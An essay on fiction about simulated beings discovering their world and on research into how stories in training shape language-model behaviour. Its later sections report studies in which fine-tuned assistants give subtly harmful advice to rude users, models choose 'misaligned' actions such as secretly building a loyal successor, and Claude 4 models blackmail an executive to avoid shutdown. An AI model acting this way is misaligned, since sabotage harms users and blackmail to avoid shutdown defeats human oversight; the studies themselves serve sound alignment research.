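# Stories in which simulated beings discover what they are, and how language-model characters replay them

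## Simulated beings in fiction and characters written by a language model

A simulated being is a mind or character that exists only inside an artificial world. Since the 1950s, science fiction writers have told stories about such beings discovering what they are, and philosophers have asked whether and how anyone could discover that they are simulated. The settings of these stories vary much more than the plots. Usually a character sees something that should not be there, or hears the truth from a stranger, and soon tries to reach the makers, the people who build or run the artificial world. The makers live in the outer world, where the simulation runs.

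Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict what comes next in a text by training on large amounts of writing, including novels and screenplays. A generated character is a figure whose words and actions a language model writes. Like the people in the stories, generated characters sometimes declare the world a fake, test it, or appeal to whoever runs it. A replay is any case in which a generated character does something known from earlier stories, whatever the cause.

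### Three kinds of people in a false world

In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from his book *Reality+* published in Nautilus, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of people whom the stories often mix. "Pure sims" live wholly inside the simulation, and their brains are part of it. Most of the people in Daniel F. Galouye's 1964 novel *Simulacron-3* are of this kind, and they are simulated beings in the sense used above. "Biosims" have biological bodies outside the simulation and receive their sensations through a connection, like Neo in *The Matrix*. The film *Free Guy* (2021) has both kinds. Guy is a background character in a video game, while his partner Molotov Girl is the game figure of a woman who lives outside it. Switching off the server would end Guy's existence but only interrupt the woman's game.

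Science fiction had characters plugged into simulations before it had characters who were themselves simulated. The entry *Virtual Reality* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the plugged-in person back at least to "The City of the Living Dead" (1930), by Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt, in which people of the future live wrapped in silver wires that supply all their sensations.

Some stories place a person in a staged or enclosed physical world. The hero of *The Truman Show* (1998) has a normal body but lives on a television set that he takes for a town. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Pocket Universe* describes a closely related type of story, in which the place a character grows up in seems to be the entire world and a web of taboos hides the truth. The entry compares those taboos to the rules parents set for children, which may explain why so many of these stories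 read like stories about growing up.

Truman can leave his world through a door, and Neo has a body to wake up in, but a simulated being can leave only if somebody in the outer world provides something for it to move into. The characters also have different evidence about their worlds, since gravity is real on a film set but is simulated along with the scenery in a simulation. Chalmers considers whether a simulated being would have any experiences a harder question than the others, and sets it aside by concentrating on people with biological brains. We can describe what such a character does in a story without answering that question.

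Of the three, a generated character most resembles the simulated being. It also belongs to the older family of characters invented by writers. Stories are themselves artificial worlds, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out, and every writer is to some degree the god of one. L. Ron Hubbard based "Typewriter in the Sky" (1940) on this idea.

### How a language model produces a character

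The procedure is short enough to give in full. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe it as a loop over tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It produces even novel-length prose just by repeating this step.

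A language model produces characters and places by the same process. It generates both the sentence in which a woman opens a drawer and the sentence in which she finds it empty. In fiction about simulations, a computer usually keeps a record of the world, and the inhabitants see what the record contains. Plain text generation doesn't need any record apart from the text, so the drawer's contents may not be determined until the model writes a sentence about them.

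Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then guesses at it with yes-or-no questions. The chatbot keeps its answers consistent and finally names an object that fits them all. If the person has the program generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Each answer had only narrowed the set of possible objects, and the chatbot had never settled on one. The paper notes that this is easy to fix by having the chatbot write its object down in hidden text at the start. Similarly, if a game program stores a map of an imaginary world and shows it to the model, a drawer in that world can have fixed contents. Anyone judging what a generated character "found" therefore has to know whether such a program was running.

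Developers first train a language model only to continue documents of all kinds. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the result a base model in *The Persona Selection Model*. In one of their examples, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. David writes her a lukewarm one. To write this, the model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants.

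A base model will also continue a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant if the preceding text looks like one. In a second phase, called post-training, developers train the model further on such conversations until the assistant's replies are the kind they want. The assistant is the character that a chat model presents by default. On this account, it is also a generated character, though developers have spent far more effort on it than on Linda or David.

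### Simulator and role-play

There are two standard ways of describing all this, and both come from the early 2020s. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a language model trained on prediction is a simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra. The comparison was with physics. The same laws govern a falling stone and a student sitting an exam, and when the student fails nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not done the reading. In the same way a model can write a liar and an honest man in one scene, and neither man's aims belong to the model. (The people who run an artificial world in fiction are often called simulators as well, which is a good reason to call them makers.)

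Shanahan and colleagues prefer to start by describing a chatbot as playing a role. Its instructions sketch the character and the conversation fills in the rest, so one can discuss what the character believes without ascribing beliefs to the software. They acknowledge that the metaphor is imperfect, because an actor studies one role in advance, while the model, more like an improviser, keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the text grows. To describe this, they adopt janus's concept of simulacra.

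The two disagree only slightly. Janus disliked the word "role-player" because it suggests someone behind the character with plans of their own. Shanahan and colleagues write that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down," and deny that there is any such person.

Researchers still use both ideas, with amendments. Marks and colleagues build on them, credit janus and Shanahan among others, and do not claim that the general picture is new. They leave open whether the picture is complete or whether something besides the assistant character also has aims that affect what a chatbot does. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis, that a model trained to predict text learns to imitate speakers because guessing a speaker's stable traits makes the text easier to predict.

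The simulator account needs amending mainly for the assistant, which a pure simulator would treat like any other character. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) tested this by measuring entropy, which is near zero when a model puts almost all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. They had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. The base version of one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, showed no such gap. When they told the chat version to play various characters, entropy was lowest when the default assistant both wrote and read the text.

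G. and Lindsey read this as a shift from simulating a character toward being one. A more modest explanation is that a model's own prose is less surprising to it, since they also find that unsurprising text lowers entropy even in a base model. The assistant is a special case on either reading, but it is harder to say how far this extends to a character in a story the assistant tells, because the experiment used roles assigned by instruction, such as pirate and scientist.

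*ANIMASK* (2026) stopped 40 books and scripts partway through and had six models play the characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, it compared what the character did with what the model chose without the character description. In about three-quarters of cases, the model's default choice was one the character would also accept. When the two differed, the model's default was more cautious. The stories drifted from the originals, becoming flatter and emotionally cooler and leaving their tensions unresolved. If the same holds for stories of discovery, a character who suspects the truth and then lets the matter drop may do so more because of the model than because of the plot.

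### Scripts and plot moves

The familiar story that a generated character repeats can be called a script, the term Roger Schank and Robert Abelson used in their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*. Furcy (1999) summarises a script as a stereotyped sequence of actions that defines a well-known situation. Schank and Abelson's standard example is the restaurant, which has roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier), props such as the menu and the bill, and four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Someone who reads only that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, paid and left will readily infer that he ate.

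People agree about scripts to a surprising degree. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked 33 Stanford students to list what people do when they go to a restaurant. Of the 730 actions listed in total, only four appeared on just one student's list. In other experiments, readers misremembered the text as stating actions that the script only implied, and when the text told events out of order, they tended to recall them in their usual order.

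A script, in the wide sense, is any familiar sequence of events with roles, learned from many stories, that lets a writer or a model predict what usually comes next. Schank observed in *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975) that an object belonging to a script can appear with "the" on its first mention. Once John is in a restaurant, for example, "the waitress" needs no introduction. This gives a test for whether a script is at work, and discovery stories pass it. Once a character has watched the same cat walk past twice, the next line can mention "the people running this place" and no reader asks which people. Nobody has been to such a place, but Bower and colleagues allow that people learn scripts second-hand as well as from experience.

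A plot move is one step of a script of this kind. The idea goes back to the folklorist Vladimir Propp, who noticed that in one Russian tale a tsar gives the hero an eagle that carries him to another kingdom, while in others an old man gives him a horse or a princess gives him a ring, with the same result. In *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928), Propp called the constant part a function, meaning a character's act defined by its significance for the course of the action, no matter who performs it or how. He counted 31 functions, and Georgetown University's *Vladimir Propp* gives examples including a prohibition, its violation, a pursuit and a rescue. He also held that functions always come in the same order, even in tales that lack some of them. Plot moves are also defined by their significance for the action, but they have no fixed order. A child throwing a stone at the horizon and a physicist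 measuring cosmic rays can both be testing the world, and either may do it before or after someone tells them the truth.

Suppose a story begins, "On the third morning Ines noticed that the baker said the same eleven words to every customer, and that the flour on his apron never moved." The sentence does not mention a simulation, but a reader already expects Ines to ask the baker something unusual, or to come back at night and find the shop missing its back wall. The opening also makes a language model assign higher probability to such continuations, and simple arithmetic with invented numbers can show why.

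If one story in a thousand is a discovery story, and a sentence like this one is 500 times as likely in a discovery story as in any other, then the sentence raises the chance that this is a discovery story from 0.1 percent to about 33 percent. If the hero soon tests the world in 60 percent of discovery stories, and does something that looks like a test in 1 percent of the rest, then the sentence also raises the chance of a test from about 1 percent to 0.33 × 0.60 + 0.67 × 0.01, or roughly 21 percent. If Ines does test the baker, her test becomes part of the text on which the model bases its next prediction. A model's predictions can follow this pattern without the model doing the calculation explicitly. Other continuations remain possible, since Ines may be ill or dreaming, or the baker may just be dull.

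Marks and colleagues report a similar real case. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, then let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about machines taking over. They argue that nothing in its training would plausibly have rewarded that goal. Because the half-sentence presupposed a secret goal, the result is not evidence that the model had one, but it does show that a model can fill a gap in a story with details from familiar stories.

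The discovery script has six main plot moves, and few stories use them all:

- Being told: someone who knows the truth explains it to the character.
- Noticing a glitch: the character sees an inconsistency and takes it as a sign that the world is artificial.
- Testing the world: the character does something on purpose to make the world give itself away.
- Reasoning to the conclusion: the character argues from general considerations, without any glitch, that the world is probably a simulation.
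- Addressing the makers: the character speaks, writes or prays to whoever runs the world.
- Leaving or staying: the character gets out, tries to, or goes on living there in full knowledge of what it is.

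## The whole sequence in one novel: Simulacron-3 and its films

Daniel F. Galouye's *Simulacron-3* contains nearly the whole discovery script, so readers can see how the plot moves work together. Galouye, a New Orleans journalist and former naval test pilot, published the novel in 1964, under that title in New York and as *Counterfeit World* in London. The SF Encyclopedia's *Galouye, Daniel F* calls it in a sense a novel-length reworking of Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel under the World" (1955), which is also about an artificial world that exists for market research.

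*Simulacron-3* is set in 2034, when pollsters are everywhere. According to a Switchel Philosopher blog post about rereading the American paperback, the law requires citizens to stop and answer any pollster who approaches them, and about a quarter of all jobs depend on polling. Hannon Fuller, chief engineer at a company called Reactions, Inc., has built a machine that could replace the pollsters. It simulates a city of 10,000 people, whose opinions and habits the company can study directly. The simulated citizens believe their city is the real world, which suits the research because people who knew their whole lives were being studied would probably behave differently.

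Fuller dies shortly before the story begins, and his assistant, Douglas Hall, takes over the machine.

### How Hall finds out

The first sign is the disappearance of Morton Lynch, the company's head of security and a close friend of Fuller. He vanishes while he is with Hall, and afterwards nobody else remembers that he existed. Hall has noticed a glitch, but he has more reason to doubt himself than the world. He has just returned from a cabin where he was recovering from seizures caused by stress and overwork, as Yoke recounts in *Counterfeit World by Daniel F. Galouye* (2019), and his old teacher Avery Collingsworth thinks he is paranoid.

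Collingsworth has a good case. If somebody had deleted Lynch from the world, from its records and from every memory except Hall's, Hall's memory would be the only evidence that Lynch had existed. The evidence would be exactly the same if Hall had imagined him. Since both explanations predict it equally well, it gives Hall no reason to move from one to the other. He should go on believing whichever was more likely beforehand, which for a man just back from sick leave is illness.

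Fuller also left behind a drawing of a Greek warrior and a tortoise. It refers to a paradox by the philosopher Zeno, in which Achilles gives a tortoise a head start in a race. By the time he reaches the tortoise's starting point, it has crawled a little further, and by the time he covers that distance it has moved again, so it seems that he can never catch it. Zeno used puzzles like this to argue that motion is an illusion. The drawing is a message to Hall, but it is so compressed that he has to half guess the answer before he can read it. It is better evidence than Lynch's absence because Fuller made it, so it doesn't depend on Hall's state of mind. But the drawing disappears too, leaving Hall with only his memory of it.

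The third glitch is much larger. Hall is driving through the country at night with Jinx, who passes for Fuller's daughter, when the road ahead stops. Beyond it there is only blackness, without even stars, until the missing landscape appears and the road continues. Fuller's enemies could have got rid of a colleague and stolen a drawing, but they could not have made the stars disappear. Hall might still be hallucinating, but as an engineer he can also imagine a machine that generates scenery only where somebody is about to look, and that this time generated it too late.

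The staff of Reactions, Inc. tell one inhabitant of the simulated city that he is simulated, so that he can report to them from inside. Galouye calls him a contact unit. While one of Hall's assistants is connected to the machine, the contact unit uses the connection to take over his body. Leaving the simulation is the last move of the script, and he makes it well before Hall does. He then tells Hall that Hall's world is a simulation too, so the contact unit still has not reached the real one.

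The contact unit now occupies the body of Hall's colleague, where other people can see and question him. This proves that a mind can move up one level, but not that there is another level above Hall's world. For that, Hall has only the contact unit's testimony. The contact unit is an unusually well-qualified witness, because he has spent his life in a world where the staff could remove people and he knows how a removal looks to those who remain.

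Hall then reasons that because he needs a contact unit to run his city, whoever runs his own world must have one too, and he starts looking for that unit. His argument depends on the assumption that the makers build their machines the way he builds his. The simulation argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003 depends on how many simulations there might be rather than on how any of them works.

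By this time Hall is wanted for the murders of Fuller and Collingsworth. Jinx finds him in hiding and tells him that she is the projection of a woman who lives in the outer world. Hall is an electronic copy of the man who operates the simulation there, and the two look identical. She once loved the operator, but he has become a sadist. *World on a Wire* (Celluloid Liberation Front, 2010) quotes Galouye's description of a man who draws "warped gratification out of watching imaginary entities go through simulated anguish." Of those who tell Hall the truth, Jinx is the first to have seen the outer world, and her account explains the disappearances, the road and the attempts on his life.

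Addressing the makers takes up little space in the novel, perhaps because Hall is already face to face with a woman from the outer world. He has worked out the day the operator will probably erase his world, and he asks her to save herself by leaving before then, but she refuses.

Hall saves his world but suffers a fatal wound. At the last moment Jinx exchanges the two men, so that the operator dies in Hall's body and Hall, who needed a body to move into, wakes up in the operator's. The outer world is almost identical to the one Hall left. Jinx tells him she will miss the operator's gift for inventing exotic names, such as Pacific and Mediterranean. Those names are on the reader's own maps, which implies that the reader lives in the simulation.

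### What the films keep and change

Rainer Werner Fassbinder filmed the novel for West German television in 1973 as *World on a Wire* (*Welt am Draht*), and Josef Rusnak directed a Hollywood version, *The Thirteenth Floor*, in 1999. Most of the novel's characters have counterparts in both films.

| | *Simulacron-3* (1964) | *World on a Wire* (1973) | *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
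| Simulated world | City of 10,000 people | World of more than 9,000 "identity units" | Los Angeles in 1937 |
| Discoverer | Douglas Hall | Fred Stiller | Douglas Hall |
| Dead inventor | Hannon Fuller | Henry Vollmer | Hannon Fuller |
| Colleague who vanishes | Morton Lynch | Günther Lause | None |
| Inhabitant who climbs a level | The contact unit | Einstein, the contact unit | Jerry Ashton, a bartender |
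| Visitor from the outer world | Jinx | Eva | Jane |
| Edge of the world | A road that stops at night | Darkness around a moving car | Landscape reduced to wireframe |

Fassbinder stays close to the book but makes the colleague's disappearance more disturbing. Moria Reviews' *World on a Wire (1973)* describes how Lause disappears at a party when Stiller looks away for a moment. Another man then insists that he has always been head of security and that Stiller has dined with him and his wife. Later Stiller enters the simulated world and sees Lause there. Hall never gets this much support for his memory of Lynch, although a doctor could argue that Stiller had seen the face on one of the institute's monitors and invented a colleague to match.

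In the film, Stiller's own side also deletes people. When one of the identity units attempts suicide, a colleague of his deletes it to keep the simulation stable. Stiller goes in to ask Einstein why it happened. So he already works in an office where deleting a person is routine maintenance before he suspects anything about his own world.

Writing for Criterion about *World on a Wire*, the critic Ed Halter describes Stiller's first trip inside the simulation. Stiller drives a truck down an empty street, amazed that he cannot tell it from a real one, until the words "Stiller, come back" flash in front of his eyes. Nothing in the street itself shows that it is simulated, so from then on he can't treat the solid look of his own street as a reason for thinking it real.

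Critics disagree about where Stiller ends up. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Welt Am Draht* entry, Galouye puts our reality on the middle level and Fassbinder puts it at the top, but the levels seem so interchangeable that none feels secure. Celluloid Liberation Front argue that Stiller has only moved into another simulation, since he wakes in similar surroundings. Matthew Cheney, in Strange Horizons, objects to calling the ending happy because, if Eva's story is true, she and Stiller have murdered the other Stiller, and the last image is of a dead body.

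*The Thirteenth Floor* draws on the television film as well as the novel. Its producer, Roland Emmerich, had grown up with Fassbinder's version, and Michael Ballhaus, one of Fassbinder's two cinematographers, was an executive producer. In the film, Hall's company in 1999 Los Angeles has built a simulation of the city in 1937. Before he dies, Fuller leaves a letter for Hall with Ashton, a bartender in the simulation, who opens it and learns that he is artificial. Hall never reads the letter, as Booker (2019) notes in *THE THIRTEENTH FLOOR (1999, Dir. Josef Rusnak)*, and the audience never learns how Fuller found out that his own world is simulated too.

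Hall still receives Fuller's instruction to drive somewhere he would never otherwise have thought of going. When he does, the landscape gives way to wireframe, the bare grid of lines from which computer artists build a scene. In Galouye's version, the road's failure is a glitch that Hall comes across while out for a drive. Rusnak turns the same image into a test. Fuller's instruction works only if the makers have saved effort by leaving out places where they expect nobody to go, and Hall goes to such a place to see whether it exists. The wireframe is strong evidence because Fuller's theory predicted a gap before Hall set out. An ordinary desert would have proved much less, since the makers might have finished that part.

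Jane then explains that Hall's world is one of thousands of simulations, and the only one whose inhabitants have built a simulation of their own. Her husband David, on whom Hall is modelled, has been taking over Hall's body to commit murders that Hall can't remember. The police detective, McBain, also works out that he is simulated. He asks Jane, half joking, whether anyone is going to unplug him. When she says no, he asks her never to interfere with his world again. This is the clearest case in the three versions of a simulated character addressing the makers.

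Rusnak's original ending was ambivalent. After test screenings, the filmmakers shot a new one in which Hall wakes in a sunny future, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Thirteenth Floor, The*. The picture then shrinks to a thin line of light and goes dark, like a monitor being switched off, which hints at yet another level.

That doubt arises in any story where one simulated world contains another. All of Hall's evidence concerns faults in the world he is leaving. Once he has climbed out, he knows that the old world was not the top level, but he has learned nothing about whether the new one is. He could look for glitches there and climb again, but he would then face the same question, much as Achilles in Fuller's drawing always has another stretch to run.

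### The discoverer is a builder

Both Halls and Stiller run artificial worlds before they learn that they live in one, so they have the technical knowledge to interpret what they see. Someone in another line of work who saw the stars go out would probably suspect a religious or medical cause, but Hall suspects a machine because he runs one. He has also met thousands of simulated people who are wrong about where they live and have no way of noticing, so he knows that feeling certain about one's own world proves little.

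When a character in a film runs a simulated world, audiences now expect the character's own world to be simulated too. Moria Reviews observes that anyone who has seen enough virtual reality films will not be surprised when this proves true of Stiller's world, though it must have been unexpected in 1973. So a programmer who builds a simulated town has become a cue in itself, like the baker in the story about Ines. The cue probably affects language models too, even when nothing in the story has gone wrong yet.

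Several later writers may have arrived at the same story independently of Galouye and Fassbinder. According to Moria Reviews, *World on a Wire* already contained the basic ideas of *Dark City*, *The Matrix* and *Inception*, but probably none of them borrowed from it, because so few people outside West Germany had seen it.

### Discovery puts the discoverer in danger

In the novel, the makers respond to discovery with force. According to Switchel Philosopher, they cause Fuller's death, remove Lynch, incite the pollsters to riot against Hall's company and try to kill Hall. When this fails to stop the project, they prepare to shut down the world. In 2019 the philosopher Preston Greene seriously raised the same fear in *The New York Times*, warning that experiments to find out whether we live in a simulation might lead its makers to end it.

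Galouye's makers also have a second motive, which would be sufficient on its own. They study Hall's world through its pollsters, and Hall's machine would put the pollsters out of work. The makers would then lose their source of answers even if nobody in Hall's world suspected it was simulated. Their need for secrecy also comes from their research, because knowing the truth would distort the opinions they study. Greene likewise assumes that the makers are researchers who need us not to know. Makers who wanted to study the weather, or to keep their ancestors company, would have less reason to care whether the people they simulated knew.

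The makers' power to edit also makes much of the violence unnecessary. If they can remove Lynch from everyone else's memory, they could presumably remove him from Hall's too, and then they wouldn't need riots or assassins. The chase makes sense only if the makers are careless or cruel, and Galouye's operator is cruel enough to enjoy watching it.

The danger helps explain why the people who know the truth in these stories seldom say it plainly. Vollmer dies before he can make his discovery public, and Lause vanishes before he can pass it on. Galouye's Fuller puts what he knows into a sketch of a tortoise. Rusnak's Fuller writes it out in a letter, but leaves the letter one level down, in a bar in the simulated 1937.

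## Evidence that stories in training change how models behave

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trace the use of novels to train language models to 2018, when OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT both learned from BookCorpus, a collection of about seven thousand novels. Fiction later made up about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA, by a count in *The Atlantic* that they cite. Roland and So compared a BERT trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus. Adding the novels markedly changed how the model produced characters, meaning plausible people who do not exist. BERT fills in missing words and is very small by current standards, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

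A model that can simulate people does not necessarily adopt their habits. Stories work as scripts only if training a model on stories in which people respond to an event with a certain action makes the model more likely to produce that action after that event, including in settings the stories never described. Several research groups tested this in 2026 by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

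### A hundred stories about insulted helpers

The most direct test is *Story Imprinting* (2026), which used a language model, Kimi-K2, to write short stories about two people, one of whom needs help with an everyday task such as planning a trip. For each story, Kimi-K2 first wrote a dialogue of about ten exchanges, using names and tasks drawn from long lists. It then added neutral third-person narration that left out the characters' thoughts.

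In the "sabotage" stories, the person asking for help suddenly becomes abusive. The helper stays calm and friendly but gives subtly harmful advice from then on. In the benign stories, everyone stays polite and the advice stays good. All the characters are human, and the prompt ruled out insults that mentioned robots or machines.

The researchers turned each story into a training example in which a user asks for a story, without mentioning the helper's habit, and the assistant supplies the story. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, by training it a little further on these examples. They made three sets of 6,000 stories, containing 0, 100 and 2,000 sabotage stories respectively, and repeated the training four times per set.

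The test conversations were requests for advice rather than stories. Another copy of GPT-4.1 played the user, who wanted help with, for example, an insulin dose or a circuit breaker that kept tripping. None of the twelve situations had appeared in the training stories. In the rude version of each conversation, the user insulted the assistant once.

After training on the set with 100 sabotage stories, 1.7 percent of the total, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. The original GPT-4.1 did so in 0.3 percent of the rude conversations, and the version trained only on benign stories did so in 0.9 percent, so training on stories in general doesn't explain the change. The model had learned to write about saboteurs but had never been trained to act as one in a conversation.

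Some of that 16 percent may be attempts to please the user rather than sabotage, since a chatbot sometimes withdraws careful advice when a user harshly criticizes it. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test with fixed messages, in which the user insulted the assistant's writing as dull and the next question presented a safe and an unsafe option in neutral terms. In one example, a user who has already mentioned an eight-month-old son asks whether to stir banana or honey into the boy's oatmeal, where honey is the unsafe option because it can give infants botulism.

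On this test, the best evidence that GPT-4.1 learned sabotage comes from the version trained with 2,000 sabotage stories. It recommended the unsafe option to rude users in 8.4 to 64.4 percent of cases, depending on the question, and almost never to polite users. The version trained with 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended it, even after an insult. Kimi-K2.6, a newer model, gave unsafe answers to rude users in 3.2 to 21.5 percent of cases after only 100 sabotage stories, but the comparison with its controls was less clear. On a question about painkillers, the version trained only on benign stories also chose the unsafe drug for 12.6 percent of rude users.

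### A preference that no character states

Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* makes it harder to argue that the model had merely learned which kinds of sentence follow an insult. In these stories, the helpers give good advice on spreadsheets and also comfort people in distress, but they never say which they prefer. Only the narration hints at it. For example, one helper reaches for the keyboard before she has looked away from her colleague, while another stops in mid-keystroke at the mention of a spreadsheet function. Two other language models checked the stories and removed any that stated the preference openly.

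The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 such stories at a time, then asked the assistant to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet task 66 percent of the time after stories about people who seemed to like spreadsheets, 43 percent after neutral stories, and 16 percent after stories about people who seemed to dislike spreadsheets. The effect extended to tasks that were not in the stories. After training on the stories about people who seemed to like spreadsheets, the model chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting books and films 61 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent after neutral stories.

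The assistant now explicitly chose to do the spreadsheet, though no character had ever said "I would rather do the spreadsheet". Discovery stories also convey a great deal through narration, such as unease through the description of a street that is slightly too tidy. A model might learn to treat such a street as suspicious even if nobody in the story remarks on it.

### Whose habits the assistant takes on

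Training data contains very different characters, and the assistant cannot take after all of them. To find out which ones influence it most, the researchers gave two kinds of character different absurd habits. In half of the 8,000 stories, a helpful and polite character starts talking about bees when told not to do something, and in the other half, a dismissive character starts talking about crows. Nothing else in a chatbot's training would produce either habit, so a chatbot that picks one up must have learned it from the corresponding stories. The researchers also repeated the training with the animals swapped.

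*Story Imprinting* describes an affinity effect, in which the assistant picks up more from characters who resemble it. The assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50 percent of test conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 percent. When a polite person asking for help replaced the dismissive character, the gap was smaller, at about 30 percent versus 20 percent.

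The resemblance can be quite indirect. In another set of stories, the helpers wore sweatshirts or drank from cups with a university's name on them. The researchers filled in the names only after the stories were finished. The assistant adopted the habit of helpers from universities like Yale and Stanford in 49.6 percent of conversations, and the habit of helpers from less prestigious ones in 21.7 percent. But in preliminary trials, stories about AIs did not affect the assistant significantly more than stories about people.

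The model had also learned the dismissive character's habit. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, crows appeared in its output more often than bees. They found a similar pattern in a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.1 Base when sample dialogues showed a helpful or a dismissive speaker.

This result is the most relevant to generated characters, because a suspicious clerk in a story is also a role that the preceding text sets up. If the affinity effect extends that far, the clerk should draw on other suspicious clerks, whatever the default assistant is like. The assistant would be more likely to pick up behavior from a discoverer who is courteous and knows a lot about computers.

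### Choosing a persona or matching a pattern

The persona selection model, the theory that Marks and colleagues set out, gives one account of how training text affects the assistant. Anthropic presents it as a possible explanation of why AI training tends to create human-like AIs. The theory treats post-training as selecting the assistant from the many characters, or personas, that a model learns to simulate in pretraining, the first phase of training. On this view, further training text works as evidence about who the assistant is:

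P(persona | training text) ∝ P(training text | persona) × P(persona)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Training on a text gives more weight to the personas that would have been likely to write it. This explains a strange result that *Story Imprinting* describes. Researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in other ways too. A malicious programmer is more likely than a helpful one to hand over insecure code, so the training shifted weight toward malicious personas. In a related experiment, training on archaic bird names made a model respond like someone from the nineteenth century.

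The insulted helpers are harder to explain this way. A kind assistant and a cruel one might both write a story about a saboteur if a user asked for one, so the story is poor evidence of which one wrote it. There is also no familiar type of person who starts talking about bees when told not to do something.

*Story Imprinting* proposes that the model matches patterns in its own internal states. In training, the model's state just after the insult in a story was always followed by harmful advice. If a real conversation puts the model into a similar enough state, harmful advice becomes more likely there too. The similarity depends partly on how the character behaved earlier, which would account for the affinity effect. The fine-tuned models also occasionally responded to the trigger with descriptive prose, as if one of the stories had resumed in the middle of a chat. This would be unlikely if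 fine-tuning had only changed the model's representation of who the assistant is.

Both accounts treat the assistant as closely related to characters in stories, but they differ on what a story must contain to affect the assistant. If persona selection were the only mechanism, a story about a clerk who finds a seam in the sky should change the assistant only if it indicates what the assistant is. If the model matches patterns, the story could make the assistant more inclined to look for seams without suggesting that the assistant lives in a simulation.

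### Changing what a model learns about AI from the start

Models encounter discovery stories during pretraining, scattered among billions of other documents, whereas fine-tuning concentrates stories at the end of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining stage. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by present standards. Each model learned from about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

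For one version, they removed text about AI and unfavourable portrayals of intelligent non-humans, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Their filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining text. For two other versions, they kept all the text and added documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved either badly or well. The added documents ranged from mock research papers and news articles to science fiction passages and film plots.

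The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one "misaligned" action, such as secretly building a successor loyal to the AI. They based 2,671 of these on articles and other online material, and wrote the extra documents to match those questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

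| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. They made no difference on the textbook questions, and on the others they raised the score from 45 to 51 percent. Each question has two answers, so a model choosing at random would score 50 percent. The extra documents may therefore have left the model with no preference. The researchers also trained each version only once, because a single run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

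The good examples in the table were mostly short and direct. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion. These improved the scores much less. The researchers suggest that this is because most of a novel is plot and scenery, while their other documents closely resembled the test questions. A model this small may also be unable to apply a lesson from a novel like this to a decision about its own successor.

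### Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic had more success with fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test. In the scenario, an AI agent reads in a company's emails that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair.

They concluded that Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, had not prepared it for this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. In their words, Claude "views the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story". In this report's terms, the email about the affair is a cue, and the blackmail comes from a script. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.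 That fits their explanation, since a different name makes the scene look less like Claude's usual work and more like fiction.

They then generated 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The stories did not target blackmail or the other test situations. A base model trained on the stories and then on ordinary chats misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one trained on the chats without the stories. The comparison model was given no extra fiction, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the characters' good conduct.

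Larger amounts of training material helped more. A large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI responding calmly to criticism or setting limits in a difficult conversation, with narration describing its thoughts. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which features of the stories matter, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

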